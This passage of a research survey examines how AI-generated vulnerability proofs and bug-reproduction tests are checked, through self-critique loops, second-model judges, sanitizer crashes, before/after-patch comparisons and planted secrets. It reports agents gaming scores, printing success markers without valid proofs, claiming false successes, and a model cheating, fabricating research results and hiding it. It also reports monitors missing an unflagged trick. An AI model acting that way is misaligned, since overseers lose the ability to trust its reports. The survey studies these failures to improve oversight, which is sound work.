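Zhao and colleagues call the behavior reward hacking, but their data don't establish why the agents did it. They checked by hand whether each PoC was valid and did not sort the invalid ones into deliberate fakes and mistakes. Two of them also read all the transcripts, but only to see whether agents had copied PoCs or related discussions from the internet, and they found no such cases. The ordinary coding agents in their comparison also had no automatic test to satisfy, since people judged the PoCs afterwards. If those agents were pursuing a reward, it came from their training, which the researchers did not observe. The term fits PoC-Gym more literally, because its agents knew they had to print a marker and some printed it without producing a valid PoC.

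BaitBench also uses the label "reward hacking" broadly. Its judges' instructions covered both deliberate exploits and "ordinary optimization" that ends up fitting the wrong target, so the label does not imply that the agent meant to cheat.

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tried to separate score hacking from honest failure by experiment. An agent had to match orders with their delivery records, and its visible score was the share of listed orders marked complete. It could inflate that score by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without evidence. Kezendirane replayed each run, undid only the suspicious step and recalculated the score. In a scripted example with six orders, one agent dropped three unfinished orders and another made honest mistakes on three. Both had perfect visible scores but had done only half the work correctly. Restoring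 the dropped orders cut the first agent's score to one half, while the second agent's score stayed the same because there was nothing to undo.

Of 60 runs with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, 14 contained one of these manipulations and 35 were honest failures. The visible score was too high in 29 of the honest failures, so treating every inflated score as reward hacking would have been wrong about twice as often as right. The proportions could be very different for stronger agents, which make fewer mistakes. Kezendirane also cites SpecBench, a benchmark for coding agents, where deliberate exploits were rare and most of the gap between visible and hidden test results came from features that did not work together.

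Other models could only partly distinguish manipulated runs from honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the strongest monitor in the study, caught 9 of the 14 manipulated runs and wrongly flagged 1 of the 35 honest failures. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14, also with one false alarm. Neither caught a trick that the prompts and rules did not cover, in which an agent raised its completion rate by adding easy orders from outside the task. Gemini usually described this step accurately but did not flag it in any of 30 runs.

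The same kind of repair could work for a PoC. In the Plexus-archiver case, someone could delete the lines that create the separate file and run the PoC again. If the marker disappeared, the malicious archive had contributed nothing to the result. That would show how the PoC passed but not why the agent wrote it that way. Kezendirane also concedes that replaying a run cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. The agent's own text is better but imperfect evidence of motive. In the Dubbo PoC, the agent wrote that merely reaching the vulnerable code could count as success, so it had at least noticed that it needed a justification.

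### Whether newer models do it less

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. A validator's success rate could be equally misleading if its developers did not check how each PoC had passed.

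The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol exploited flaws in the test setup, dug out solutions it was not meant to see and then tried to hide what it had done. Honest error would not explain why it tried to hide this. In its system card for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

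The rate of detected cheating depends on how closely evaluators look as well as on the model. METR had access to Sol's unedited reasoning, which may have made cheating easier to find. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR considered it a good sign that OpenAI had detected and reported the behavior. Transformer also reports that Apollo Research, another early tester, found that Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had, which leaves evaluators with less text from which to judge how Sol understood the task.

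The later GPT-6 Astra drew fewer misbehavior flags than Sol in OpenAI's simulation, but those flags are too broad to show whether false claims have become rarer. Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend among models up to late 2025, although the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that a fixed benchmark can give a false impression of progress, because models that learn to solve its problems honestly have less reason to cheat on them but may cheat on harder tasks instead. If the same holds for bug validation, newer models may produce fewer false proofs for simple bugs but continue to produce them for difficult ones.

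### What the cause implies for remedies

If incentives are the main cause, developers have to change how they reward false claims. They can include false reports in training and test sets and reward agents for rejecting them. They can also penalize false claims and use checkers that catch more of them. Asking agents to be honest is easier, but BaitBench's validity rule had only a small effect. Agents may also learn to satisfy any check they can foresee, as some did with PoC-Gym's marker.

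If the main cause is error, a penalty can make the validator useless. In the illustration, suppose the checker catches 90 percent of false proofs and the penalty is 1. An agent that can tell its real proofs from its false ones would lose 0.8 points on average by submitting a false one, so its best strategy is to submit only real ones. An agent that cannot tell them apart would lose 0.62 points on average for each PoC it submits, so its best strategy is to reject every report. That eliminates the false successes but also loses the 10 percent of reports it could have proved. This agent needs better evidence about its own runs, such as a sanitizer report, a list of the functions the program reached, or the result of the same test on a harmless input.

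A misleading prompt is the easiest cause to fix, because developers can ask the agent whether the bug exists before they ask for a PoC. If agents lose track in long runs, a new agent can take over with only the PoC and the saved logs.

Some remedies work whatever the cause. A fresh run exposes false output whether the agent made it up or confused it with an older log. Asking the same agent to look again could correct an oversight, but it is less certain to help, because in 113 of the BaitBench runs the agent had already questioned its own method and submitted the result anyway.

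## Letting the model check its own work

The simplest way to decide whether a PoC proves a bug is to let the agent that wrote it judge. The agent has already read the relevant code, has a record of the inputs it tried, and can run the PoC and read the output. A separate checker would have to reread much of the same code. The agent can also assess bugs that no sanitizer detects, such as the Firefox slowdown, because it needs only the report and the output. Its verdicts should also improve whenever a better model comes out.

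In systems built on this idea, the agent writes a test, runs it, reads the output, criticizes the result and revises the test, repeating these steps until it accepts the test or runs out of attempts. Two systems from 2026 show how well this works.

### Five rounds of self-critique

*Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* presents PoVSmith, which tries to show that an attacker can exploit a known vulnerability in a Java library through an application that uses the library. PoVSmith is given an example test that triggers the vulnerability in the library directly. One such test shows that a vulnerable version of Dom4j, an XML library, accepts the illegal name "element>name" for an element.

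OpenAI's Codex, running the model GPT-5.2-Codex, first looks for a public method in the application that leads to the flawed library function. It then writes a test that sends the same malicious input through that method. In the Dom4j case, Codex found a method that writes a phone book as XML, passed it the illegal name, and made the test fail if the method accepted that name.

Codex's instructions limit the loop to five rounds, but it made seven or more attempts for about 20 percent of the tests. A script then builds and runs the finished test again, and another model, GPT-5.1, reads the test and the new log and gives a separate verdict.

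PoVSmith's developers checked all 152 of its tests by hand and found that 84 demonstrated the vulnerability. They also compared PoVSmith with an older method that has a model write a test without running or revising it. On a sample of 33 tasks, PoVSmith produced 23 valid tests and the older method produced 5, even though the older method used a more recent model, GPT-5.4. Running and revising the tests is probably not the only reason for the difference, since the older method also gave the model less of the program to read.

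Codex judged its own tests poorly. It was right about 94 of the 152, or 62 percent, while accepting every test would have been right for 84, or 55 percent. GPT-5.1 was right about 103, or 68 percent. It accepted half of the 68 invalid tests and rejected 15 of the 84 valid ones, so about a third of the tests it accepted were false successes. It also reported high confidence in every verdict, so its confidence could not be used to find the doubtful ones.

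On the 33 sample tasks, the developers tried two other coding agents in place of Codex.

| Agent and model | Tests the agent claimed as successes | Valid tests | Correct verdicts by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 31 | 23 | 24 of 33 |
| Gemini Code Assist, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 11 | 26 of 33 |
| Mistral Vibe, Devstral 2 | 18 | 12 | 24 of 33 |

At least eight of Codex's 31 claims must have been false, compared with at least two of Gemini's 13 and at least six of Mistral's 18. Codex wrote the most valid tests, but its success rate was 70 percent, not the 94 percent implied by its own count.

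Many of the failures came from tasks that may have had no solution. In 37 of the 152 tasks, the application did not show the vulnerable behavior, either because its developers had worked around the flaw or because it used the library in a way that was not exploitable. Codex did not recognize this and wrote tests anyway. A validator given a false bug report faces a similar problem, since there is no bug to reproduce.

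### Comparing the failure with the report

*ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for accepting a test, which should fail while the bug exists and pass once someone has fixed it. The system works from human-written bug reports about Python projects. The agent locates the suspicious code, works out a probable cause and plans the inputs and checks before it writes a test.

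If the test passes on the buggy program, the agent has to revise it. If the test fails, the agent still has to compare the report, the test and the execution result, a step that Zhang and colleagues call triadic review. It accepts the test only if all of the following are true:

- The test exercises the reported behavior under the reported conditions.
- The test failed because of what it checks, and not because of a syntax error, a missing package or a similar accident.
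- The failure matches the report, for example in its error message or type of error.

Otherwise the agent revises the test and runs it again, for up to 20 rounds.

One bug report was about Django, a framework for building websites. When Django saved and reloaded a message with an empty text field, the field came back as a missing value. ReProAgent's test repeated these steps and checked that the field was still an empty string. A test that didn't configure Django would also fail, but the review should reject it because that failure is unrelated to the field.

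With GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, ReProAgent produced valid tests for 156 of 267 bugs (58 percent) in one benchmark and 303 of 431 (70 percent) in another. Zhang and colleagues counted a test as valid only if it failed on the buggy program and passed on the repaired one, so the agent's own assessment did not affect the score. OpenHands, a general coding agent, reached 38 and 62 percent with the same model. ReProAgent cost an average of $0.14 per bug, and OpenHands cost $0.11.

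The feedback rounds and the review seem to matter a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues removed both from a version that used the model Qwen3-Coder, its success rate fell from 57 to 19 percent on the first benchmark and from 60 to 23 percent on the second. But they removed the two together, so their effects can't be separated, and most of the benefit may have come from running the test and seeing the errors, with little from the review.

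The ReProAgent results also do not show how often the review accepted a bad test. ReProAgent produced no valid test for 111 bugs in the first benchmark. It may have given up on most of these, which would lose a developer some time waiting, or it may have accepted a bad test for most of them, in which case more than a third of the tests a developer received would be worthless. Every bug in both benchmarks was real, so the results also do not show how the review handles a false report.

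### When the agent defines success

In a self-checking loop, the same model chooses what counts as success, writes the code that reports it, and then judges the report. A mistake in the first step can therefore go undetected in the other two.

Some bug-repair agents rely on a very simple version of this. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) studied five repair agents on 500 SWE-bench tasks. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both released in 2024. One of them, Agentless, writes a short program that prints "Issue reproduced" when it observes the bug and "Issue resolved" when the bug is gone. These messages are only as reliable as the conditions the model wrote for printing them. PoC-Gym's marker had the same weakness, even though the model was instructed not to print it blindly.

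Ceka and colleagues themselves used these phrases to decide whether Agentless had reproduced a bug, and used similar messages in the logs of another agent, SWE-agent. By this measure, the two agents' tests triggered the bug in 41 to 57 percent of tasks. The real rate may be lower, because a program can print the phrase without triggering the bug.

Ceka and colleagues also looked for repairs that passed the agent's own test but failed the benchmark's tests. This happened in 17 to 26 percent of the tasks for which SWE-agent produced a repair, and in 4 to 5 percent for Agentless. In these cases, the agent's test may still have captured one real instance of the bug, and the repair may have fixed only that instance. They credit Agentless's lower rate to its fixed sequence of steps. But its repairs also passed its own tests less often, which left fewer opportunities for a mismatch, so the lower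 rate does not prove that Agentless wrote better tests.

One of PoVSmith's invalid tests checked a plausible condition that did not show whether the attack worked. Fastjson, a Java library for the data format JSON, had a flaw that could let an attacker run code. Codex's test passed the example's data to the application but checked Fastjson's version number instead of looking for the attack's effect. It raised an error about a "vulnerable fastjson version" if the number was below 1.2.83.

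The message was accurate, but a version number does not show that anyone can exploit the flaw through this application. The test also nearly met the instructions, which called for an error on a vulnerable version and a different result on a repaired one. PoVSmith's developers plan to run future tests against both versions of the library. That would probably not expose this test, because the repaired version also has a different version number.

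### A fresh run

A second check is most useful when it makes mistakes on different PoCs from the first. A validator can make the two checks more independent by running the PoC again, starting the checker without the writer's history, or using another model as the checker.

PoVSmith's final assessment does all of these at once, so the rise in accuracy from 62 to 68 percent could be due to any of them. Its developers think the new log was probably responsible. Codex had based its verdicts on its own account of its test runs, which could contain hallucinations. In nine cases, for example, Codex wrongly concluded that the program had compiled, a mistake that an automatic build reveals immediately.

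*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) draws on research on model judges to argue more generally that an evaluator should grade records kept by external systems instead of the transcript in which an agent describes its own work. For an SQL injection, such a record could be the database's log of the queries it received. Rerunning the PoC gives only part of this protection, since the Fastjson test would print the same message again.

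### A fresh context

A checker that sees the writer's reasoning also sees the writer's conclusion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a hint matters. They gave four models the records of other agents' finished tasks, along with tools for running code, reading files and querying databases. Each model judged every task three times without a hint and three times with a false sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict.

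Adding that sentence reversed up to 40 percent of the verdicts that a model had otherwise got right. In one task, which required moving 200 rows of data to a new database, the judge confirmed that all the rows had arrived but still failed the agent because of the supposed expert. In between 67 and 75 percent of the harmful changes for the two Claude models in the study, the model investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the hint.

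Using a stronger judge did not solve the problem, since the Claude models were about as susceptible as the two open models. Longer investigations did not solve it either. The Claude models changed correct verdicts somewhat more often when they took more steps, although this may be because difficult tasks require more steps and leave more room for doubt.

A PoC writer's statement that its exploit worked could influence a checker in the same way, but probably less strongly. In a related experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an expert's opinion had the largest effect, and an earlier model judge's opinion had the smallest, though still substantial, effect. False claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of the five task sets. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, the set most similar to bug validation.

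Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures reduced the effect without removing it, and also blocked hints that would have corrected a wrong verdict. Withholding the writer's conclusion from the checker altogether, as ANYPoC does, is probably safer.

But a fresh context adds no new knowledge. Ceka and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write up to 40 separate tests for each of 50 bugs. For 11 of the bugs, no test worked under any setting, and when a report was vague, the model repeated the same faulty logic. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, the tests failed in more ways and the success rate dropped from 46 to about 42 percent. These experiments concern writing tests, but a model that judges the same PoC several times may well repeat its mistakes too.

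### A different model

One common reason for choosing a different model as the checker is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly, but the evidence for self-preference is weaker than it appears. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model may favor its own wrong answer simply because the problem is too hard for it to judge. To demonstrate self-preference, researchers must show that the model favors its own wrong answers more than equally wrong ones from a model of similar ability.

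*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) made a related comparison on tasks where agents call software tools, measuring how far each judge's accuracy scores differed from those of an automatic check. GPT-5.4 scored its own work 0.012 too high on average. Its average error on four other models' work ranged from 0.024 too low to 0.034 too high, so it showed no overall bias toward its own work. The benchmark could not rule out a bias in judging whether the calls were in the right order.

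Brown and colleagues found a possible sign of self-preference in the other direction. On two sets of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had carried out itself, false hints changed Sonnet's verdicts less often than Claude Opus 4.7's, though the two models may differ for other reasons. PoVSmith provides little evidence either way. GPT-5.1 was right about two fewer tests from Codex, which uses a related model, than from Gemini, and a difference of two in 33 could easily be due to chance.

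Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because they can occur even if no model favors its own work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random choices would have matched 33 percent of the time. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

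Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This made less accurate models look better than they were, especially those from the grader's company, because any mistake they shared with the grader counted as correct. Their percentages do not carry over directly to PoCs, since two checkers that both give a wrong yes-or-no verdict necessarily agree. The relevant measure for PoCs is how often both checkers are wrong about the same one.

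Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that comes closer to this. It builds on the formula

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In the basic version, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The formula subtracts this chance agreement, so κ is 0 for models that are no more alike than chance and 1 for models that always agree. Goel and colleagues refined it to use the probability each model gives to each answer, which also distinguishes between different wrong answers. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even in comparisons limited to models from different developers.

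They also had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were similar to them. After controlling for the models' actual accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent.

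These results partly support the hope that self-checking will improve with better models. In the Qwen2.5 family, real accuracy influenced the largest judge's scores about twice as much as the smallest judge's, while similarity influenced the largest judge's scores slightly less. But if stronger models also make more similar mistakes, adding another strong model as a checker will help less. All nine judges were open models from 2024, and none judged PoCs.

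PoVSmith's figures can show how much shared mistakes might matter. Suppose a second judge has the same error rates as GPT-5.1, and PoVSmith accepts a test only if both judges do. If each judge accepts a given kind of test with probability p, and the correlation between their verdicts on that kind is ρ, both accept it with probability

p² + ρ·p(1 − p).

For GPT-5.1, p was 0.50 for invalid tests and 0.82 for valid ones.

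| Correlation between the judges (ρ) | Invalid tests accepted, of 68 | Valid tests accepted, of 84 | Share of accepted tests that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 17 | 57 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 26 | 63 | 29% |
| 1 (identical verdicts) | 34 | 69 | 33% |

If both judges always give the same verdict, the second adds nothing. Even with a fully independent second judge, almost a quarter of the accepted tests are still invalid, and 12 more valid tests are rejected, because each judge makes so many mistakes.

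Another option is to have the second model examine the first judge's reasoning instead of repeating its task. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) takes this approach, which could catch a judge that found the right evidence but then followed a hint instead. The paper cites earlier research in which stronger reasoning models showed larger judging biases, so it recommends choosing the auditor by its known biases, even when a stronger model is available.

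## Mechanical checks outside the model

A second model used as a judge makes many of the same mistakes as the first. Another approach is to accept a claim only if an ordinary program that the agent cannot influence confirms it. The agent still chooses the inputs, reads the output and explains the bug, but no model decides whether the claim is accepted.

A crash detector never reads the agent's closing message, so a confident tone cannot sway it. It also makes repeated attempts safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bug report is false and a checker wrongly accepts 2 percent of the PoCs that agents write for it. If the validator makes 20 independent attempts and keeps any PoC that passes, the chance of a false success is

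1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

If the checker never accepts a false PoC, the chance stays at zero however many attempts the validator makes.

### Naptime and Big Sleep

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, called this idea "perfect verification" when they presented their system Naptime. They argued that researchers can structure the search for vulnerabilities so that a program verifies each solution "with absolute certainty."

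Naptime gave a language model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a reporting tool. When the agent reported success, a separate component called the Controller checked for the success condition, usually a crash in a program built with AddressSanitizer. The agent could also use the reporting tool to give up when it was unable to make more progress.

Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a set of small generated programs from Meta. On its memory-corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.36 with one attempt per program and 0.76 with 20. When they reviewed the results, they found that some programs had a much easier crash than the intended one. A function called decode_char contained an assertion, a line that stops the program if an assumption is false, and any character other than a hexadecimal digit triggered it. With the assertion removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score with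 20 attempts fell to 0.55. The Controller had correctly reported that the programs crashed, but many of the crashes did not involve the flaw under test.

Naptime later became Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. In 2024, a Big Sleep agent using Gemini 1.5 Pro found a previously unknown flaw in the database engine SQLite. The agent had been given a recent code change and told to look for related bugs. Google Project Zero (2024) published parts of the run. The agent's first test failed because it needed an extension that was not installed, and the debugger showed that the program had neither crashed nor reached the agent's breakpoint. After several more steps, a one-line query stopped SQLite at a failed assertion. The bug the agent reproduced was slightly different from the one it first suspected.

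That assertion exists only in debugging builds. In the release build that Project Zero tested, the same query corrupts memory in a way that an attacker could probably exploit. Because the crashes in decode_char and SQLite were both failed assertions, a crash detector alone cannot distinguish the accident of the benchmark in decode_char from the serious vulnerability in SQLite.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

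DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition between fully automated systems, applied the same principle. *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security* (2024), which uses the competition's framework, describes the task as generating inputs that trigger known sanitizers. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) shows how one team's system generated such inputs.

Theori's system first used a cheap model to score each bug report for plausibility. An agent then read the surrounding code and added to the report the conditions for triggering the bug. Three agents then worked in parallel to write an input that would crash the program. When code outside the agents detected a crash, it saved the input and stopped all three.

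In a practice round, the organizers hid a backdoor in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program. An agent triggered it but never saw the evidence, because the crash produced about 60 kilobytes of output, too much to return to the model. The agent received only a message to try another approach. Code outside the model had already detected the crash and logged the input. A system that relied on the agent's own account could easily have missed this success.

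The agents also found many crashes in SQLite that the organizers had not planted. Theori judged that most were not security-critical, but at least two were, and SQLite's developers fixed those.

### Crashing before the fix but not after it

The simplest mechanical check runs the PoC on a build with a sanitizer and looks for a crash report. A crash proves that the input triggers an error the sanitizer can detect, but not that it is the error in the bug report. A stricter check also compares the function and error type with those in the bug report, but it can reject valid PoCs because a crash often appears some distance from the mistake that caused it.

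If developers have already fixed the bug, a checker can run the PoC on the versions from before and after the fix. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest benchmark of this kind, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects, nearly all of them written in C or C++. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, which supplied a crashing input for each one.

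In CyberGym's main task, the agent receives the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and must produce a single input file as the PoC. A script sends the file to a server, which runs the vulnerable program on it and returns the exit code and output, so the agent can revise the file and try again. The PoC counts as a success only if it causes a sanitizer crash in the vulnerable version and none in the patched version, which the agent does not have.

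Checking the patched version was important because 759 PoCs across all the experiments crashed it too. Most triggered a different flaw from the one assigned, partly because agents had instructions to stop as soon as they caused a crash. Wang and colleagues traced some of these crashes to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities in the latest versions of the programs, so the PoCs were useful even though they did not prove the assigned bugs.

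Other PoCs crashed the patched version because the patch was incomplete. One flaw in GDAL, a library for map data, took three separate changes to fix, and an agent's PoC still triggered it in the same place after the first change. The scoring rule would have rejected this valid PoC. Wang and colleagues found 18 such cases and replaced each patched version with one that fully fixed the flaw.

The best single model in the original comparison, Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9 percent of the tasks. GPT-5 reached 22.0 percent on a random sample of 300 tasks when allowed to reason at length. Scores have since risen quickly. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* gives 83.1 percent for Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 and argues that the security industry should move on to harder tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*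 reports OpenAI's figures from June 2026, which are 85.6 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8 percent for Mythos 5.

This rise strengthens the case for mechanical checks, because a validator that requires a crash also rejects every real bug that its agent cannot trigger. It would reject more than four in five of the CyberGym bugs at Claude Sonnet 4's success rate, but only about one in seven at GPT-5.5-Cyber's. The share rejected is likely to be larger in practice, since a fuzzer had already triggered every CyberGym bug. All of the bugs were also public by April 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training, though Wang and colleagues found no significant sign of this in four older models.

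CyberGym scores a run as a failure whether the agent gives up or wrongly announces success. This keeps false claims from inflating the success rate, but the rate does not show how often agents make them. In about 30 percent of the runs with GPT-4.1, the agent stopped early for one of these two reasons.

### The same rule without crashes

A failing test can serve as evidence of a bug in place of a crash. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-version rule to bugs in agent harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and memory. Such a bug may produce a wrong result without a memory error, so AgentBug-Smith generates a test that checks the result. The test must fail on the buggy version in the way the bug report describes and pass on the patched version. If it does not, an agent revises it and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

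The test must also run the real code. Programmers often replace part of a system with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. AgentBug-Smith allows mocks only for the model provider and the network, where real responses would vary from run to run. It prohibits mocks of the functions under test. The fake script engine in the Dubbo PoC would break this rule.

Comparing a PoC's behavior on the vulnerable and patched versions of a library also exposes imitations like the Plexus-archiver PoCs, which never called the library and so behave the same on both. It would not catch PoVSmith's Fastjson test, which checked only the version number.

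Cheng and colleagues report that AgentBug-Smith reproduced more harness bugs than two systems designed for general software, with success rates 10.67 to 27.56 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the comparison system. However, the agent could read the developers' patch while writing the test, an advantage that a validator of new bugs would lack. A program can easily check the rule's requirement that the test fail on one version and pass on the other, but its requirement that the failure match a description in ordinary English takes some judgment to check.

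### Reaching the sink

Instrumentation is extra code that records what a program does as it runs. To check whether a PoC reaches the sink, the operator adds a recording step there, runs the PoC and looks for the entry in the log. A debugger can provide the same information through a breakpoint, as it did in Big Sleep. Theori had an agent with a debugger do this kind of check. While another agent was trying to trigger an integer overflow in FreeRDP, the debugging agent reported that the input never reached the suspect function because the program had rejected an identifier earlier in the data. The agent attempting the overflow eventually succeeded, after about 40 minutes and $4.25 in model costs.

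This check catches PoCs that never reach the vulnerable code, provided the instrumentation is at the right line. Even then, as in PoC-Gym, reaching that line does not prove that the PoC exploits the vulnerability.

The log becomes more useful if it includes the data that arrived. For an SQL injection, the instrumentation could record the finished query just before the database receives it. A checker could then test whether the attacker's text became part of the command or remained a plain value.

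### Retrieving a planted secret

A planted secret tests the result of an attack rather than the steps that led to it. The operator generates a random string and puts it somewhere that normal use of the program cannot expose, such as a protected file or another user's account. The PoC must return the string, and a program compares it with the original. If the string has 32 random hexadecimal digits, the chance of guessing it is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

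The idea comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve security puzzles to uncover hidden "flags" (The Decoder, *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*). *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests language-model agents on 40 tasks from professional contests. In a run from *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), a GPT-4o agent finished by revealing a flag from a remote service.

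A correct string is strong evidence that the PoC got past some protection, but it does not identify the bug. The agent may have used another vulnerability, a weak password or a mistake in the test setup. The method also suits only flaws that let an attacker read data or run commands, because a bug that just stops the program cannot return a string.

The secret must be obtainable only by exploiting the vulnerability. Wang and colleagues gave a flag to some CyberGym agents because those agents were built for capture-the-flag contests, but the server returned it after any crash, so the flag proved no more than a crash report would.

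### A crash from the wrong bug

The invented program songinfo illustrates how these checks differ. It reads past the end of its 16-byte title buffer whenever the length byte in a music file exceeds 16. Suppose that after printing the title it also displays a cover picture, using a function draw_cover that reads past the end of another buffer if the picture data is cut short.

An agent receives the report about print_title and submits a file with a 12-letter title and a truncated picture. The program prints the title correctly, moves on to the picture and crashes. AddressSanitizer reports a buffer overflow, the same type of error that the bug report describes, so the agent claims success.

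To plant the secret, the operator puts a random 24-character string in an ordinary build's memory, directly after the title buffer. A PoC with a length byte of 40 prints the whole string. The table compares that valid PoC with the one that crashes in draw_cover.

| Check | Valid PoC, length byte 40 | PoC that crashes in draw_cover |
|---|---|---|
| The sanitizer reports a crash | Accepts | Accepts |
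| The crash is in print_title | Accepts | Rejects |
| The crash disappears once developers fix print_title | Accepts | Rejects |
| The line that prints the title ran | Accepts | Accepts |
| The output contains the secret | Accepts | Rejects |
| The crash disappears when the length byte is set to 12 | Accepts | Rejects |

The instrumentation accepts the wrong PoC because songinfo prints every title with the same line of code. It would reject the PoC if it also recorded the position of each byte, since a 12-letter title never makes the program go past the end of the buffer.

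Comparing versions can also fail. If the developers repaired both functions in one change, the wrong PoC would crash the old version and run cleanly on the new one, so the check would accept it. Wang and colleagues tried to exclude patches that fixed several problems at once, which reduces this risk. The check can also reject a valid PoC. For example, a file with a length byte of 40 and a truncated picture crashes the old version in print_title, but the repaired version gets past the title and crashes in draw_cover. Comparing the two crash reports would show that the crashes occurred in different functions.

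### Writing the fix first

The most useful of these comparisons needs a patched version, which doesn't exist for the newly discovered bugs that validators mainly handle. One option is to have an agent write a candidate fix and run the PoC with and without it. In songinfo, the fix would be a line that limits the number of printed bytes to 16. The valid PoC would no longer crash the program once that line was added, but the wrong one still would.

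The fix should come from the bug report alone, before anyone has a PoC. An agent that writes the fix after seeing the crash may repair draw_cover, and the wrong PoC would then pass. A fix can also be too broad. If it made songinfo reject every file, no PoC would crash the program, so the candidate version must still handle ordinary files correctly. According to Wang and colleagues, automatically checking that a patch preserves a program's functions and adds no new flaws is an unsolved problem.

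Theori's system sometimes wrote the patch before the PoC, though it did this to save time in the competition rather than to test the PoC. For one overflow in SQLite, the later PoC showed that the first patch was incomplete, and the system wrote another. For a second overflow nearby, the first patch worked. When a PoC still crashes the patched version, as with the first overflow, either the fix is incomplete or the PoC has triggered a different bug, and the exit code alone is not enough to tell which.

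OpenAI's Codex Security also combines several of these steps. According to The Decoder, it checks whether the suspect code is reachable, writes a targeted patch and verifies the result, and a person approves every change. A fix is better evidence when a person has read it, but reading it takes some of the time that a validator is supposed to save.

The check in the last row of the table does not require a fix. It compares two runs of the same program that differ only in the supposed cause, as ANYPoC's Firefox test did. But if the harmless file differs from the malicious one in several ways, the comparison does not establish which difference mattered.

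### Bugs that do not crash

CyberGym covers only errors that sanitizers can detect, mostly memory errors. Wang and colleagues defend this by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which such errors account for more than 70 percent of high-severity vulnerabilities. They acknowledge that logic errors and cryptographic weaknesses need other methods.

If an online shop lets a customer open someone else's invoice by changing a number in the web address, nothing crashes and the server returns a normal page. A planted secret works well as a check for this bug. The operator creates two accounts, puts a random string in the second account's invoice and lets the PoC log in only to the first. If the string comes back, the PoC has read the other account's invoice.

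This check is mechanical only because someone has already decided that customers may not see each other's invoices. Each new type of logic error requires another such decision and another check. If a language model makes the decision and writes the check, an error in its understanding of the program becomes part of the check, as happened when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote PoC-Gym's test for Plexus-utils. Developers can reduce the problem by writing their assumptions into the program as assertions, which turn some logic errors into crashes. SQLite's assertion helped Big Sleep this way, but assertions can also fail for trivial reasons, as the one in decode_char did.

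### Misuse of internal functions

A crash check also accepts PoCs that misuse internal functions. The usual remedy is to require every PoC to use a fixed entry point. In CyberGym, for example, an agent can submit only a data file, which the server passes to a program the agent cannot change, so the agent cannot call internal functions directly.

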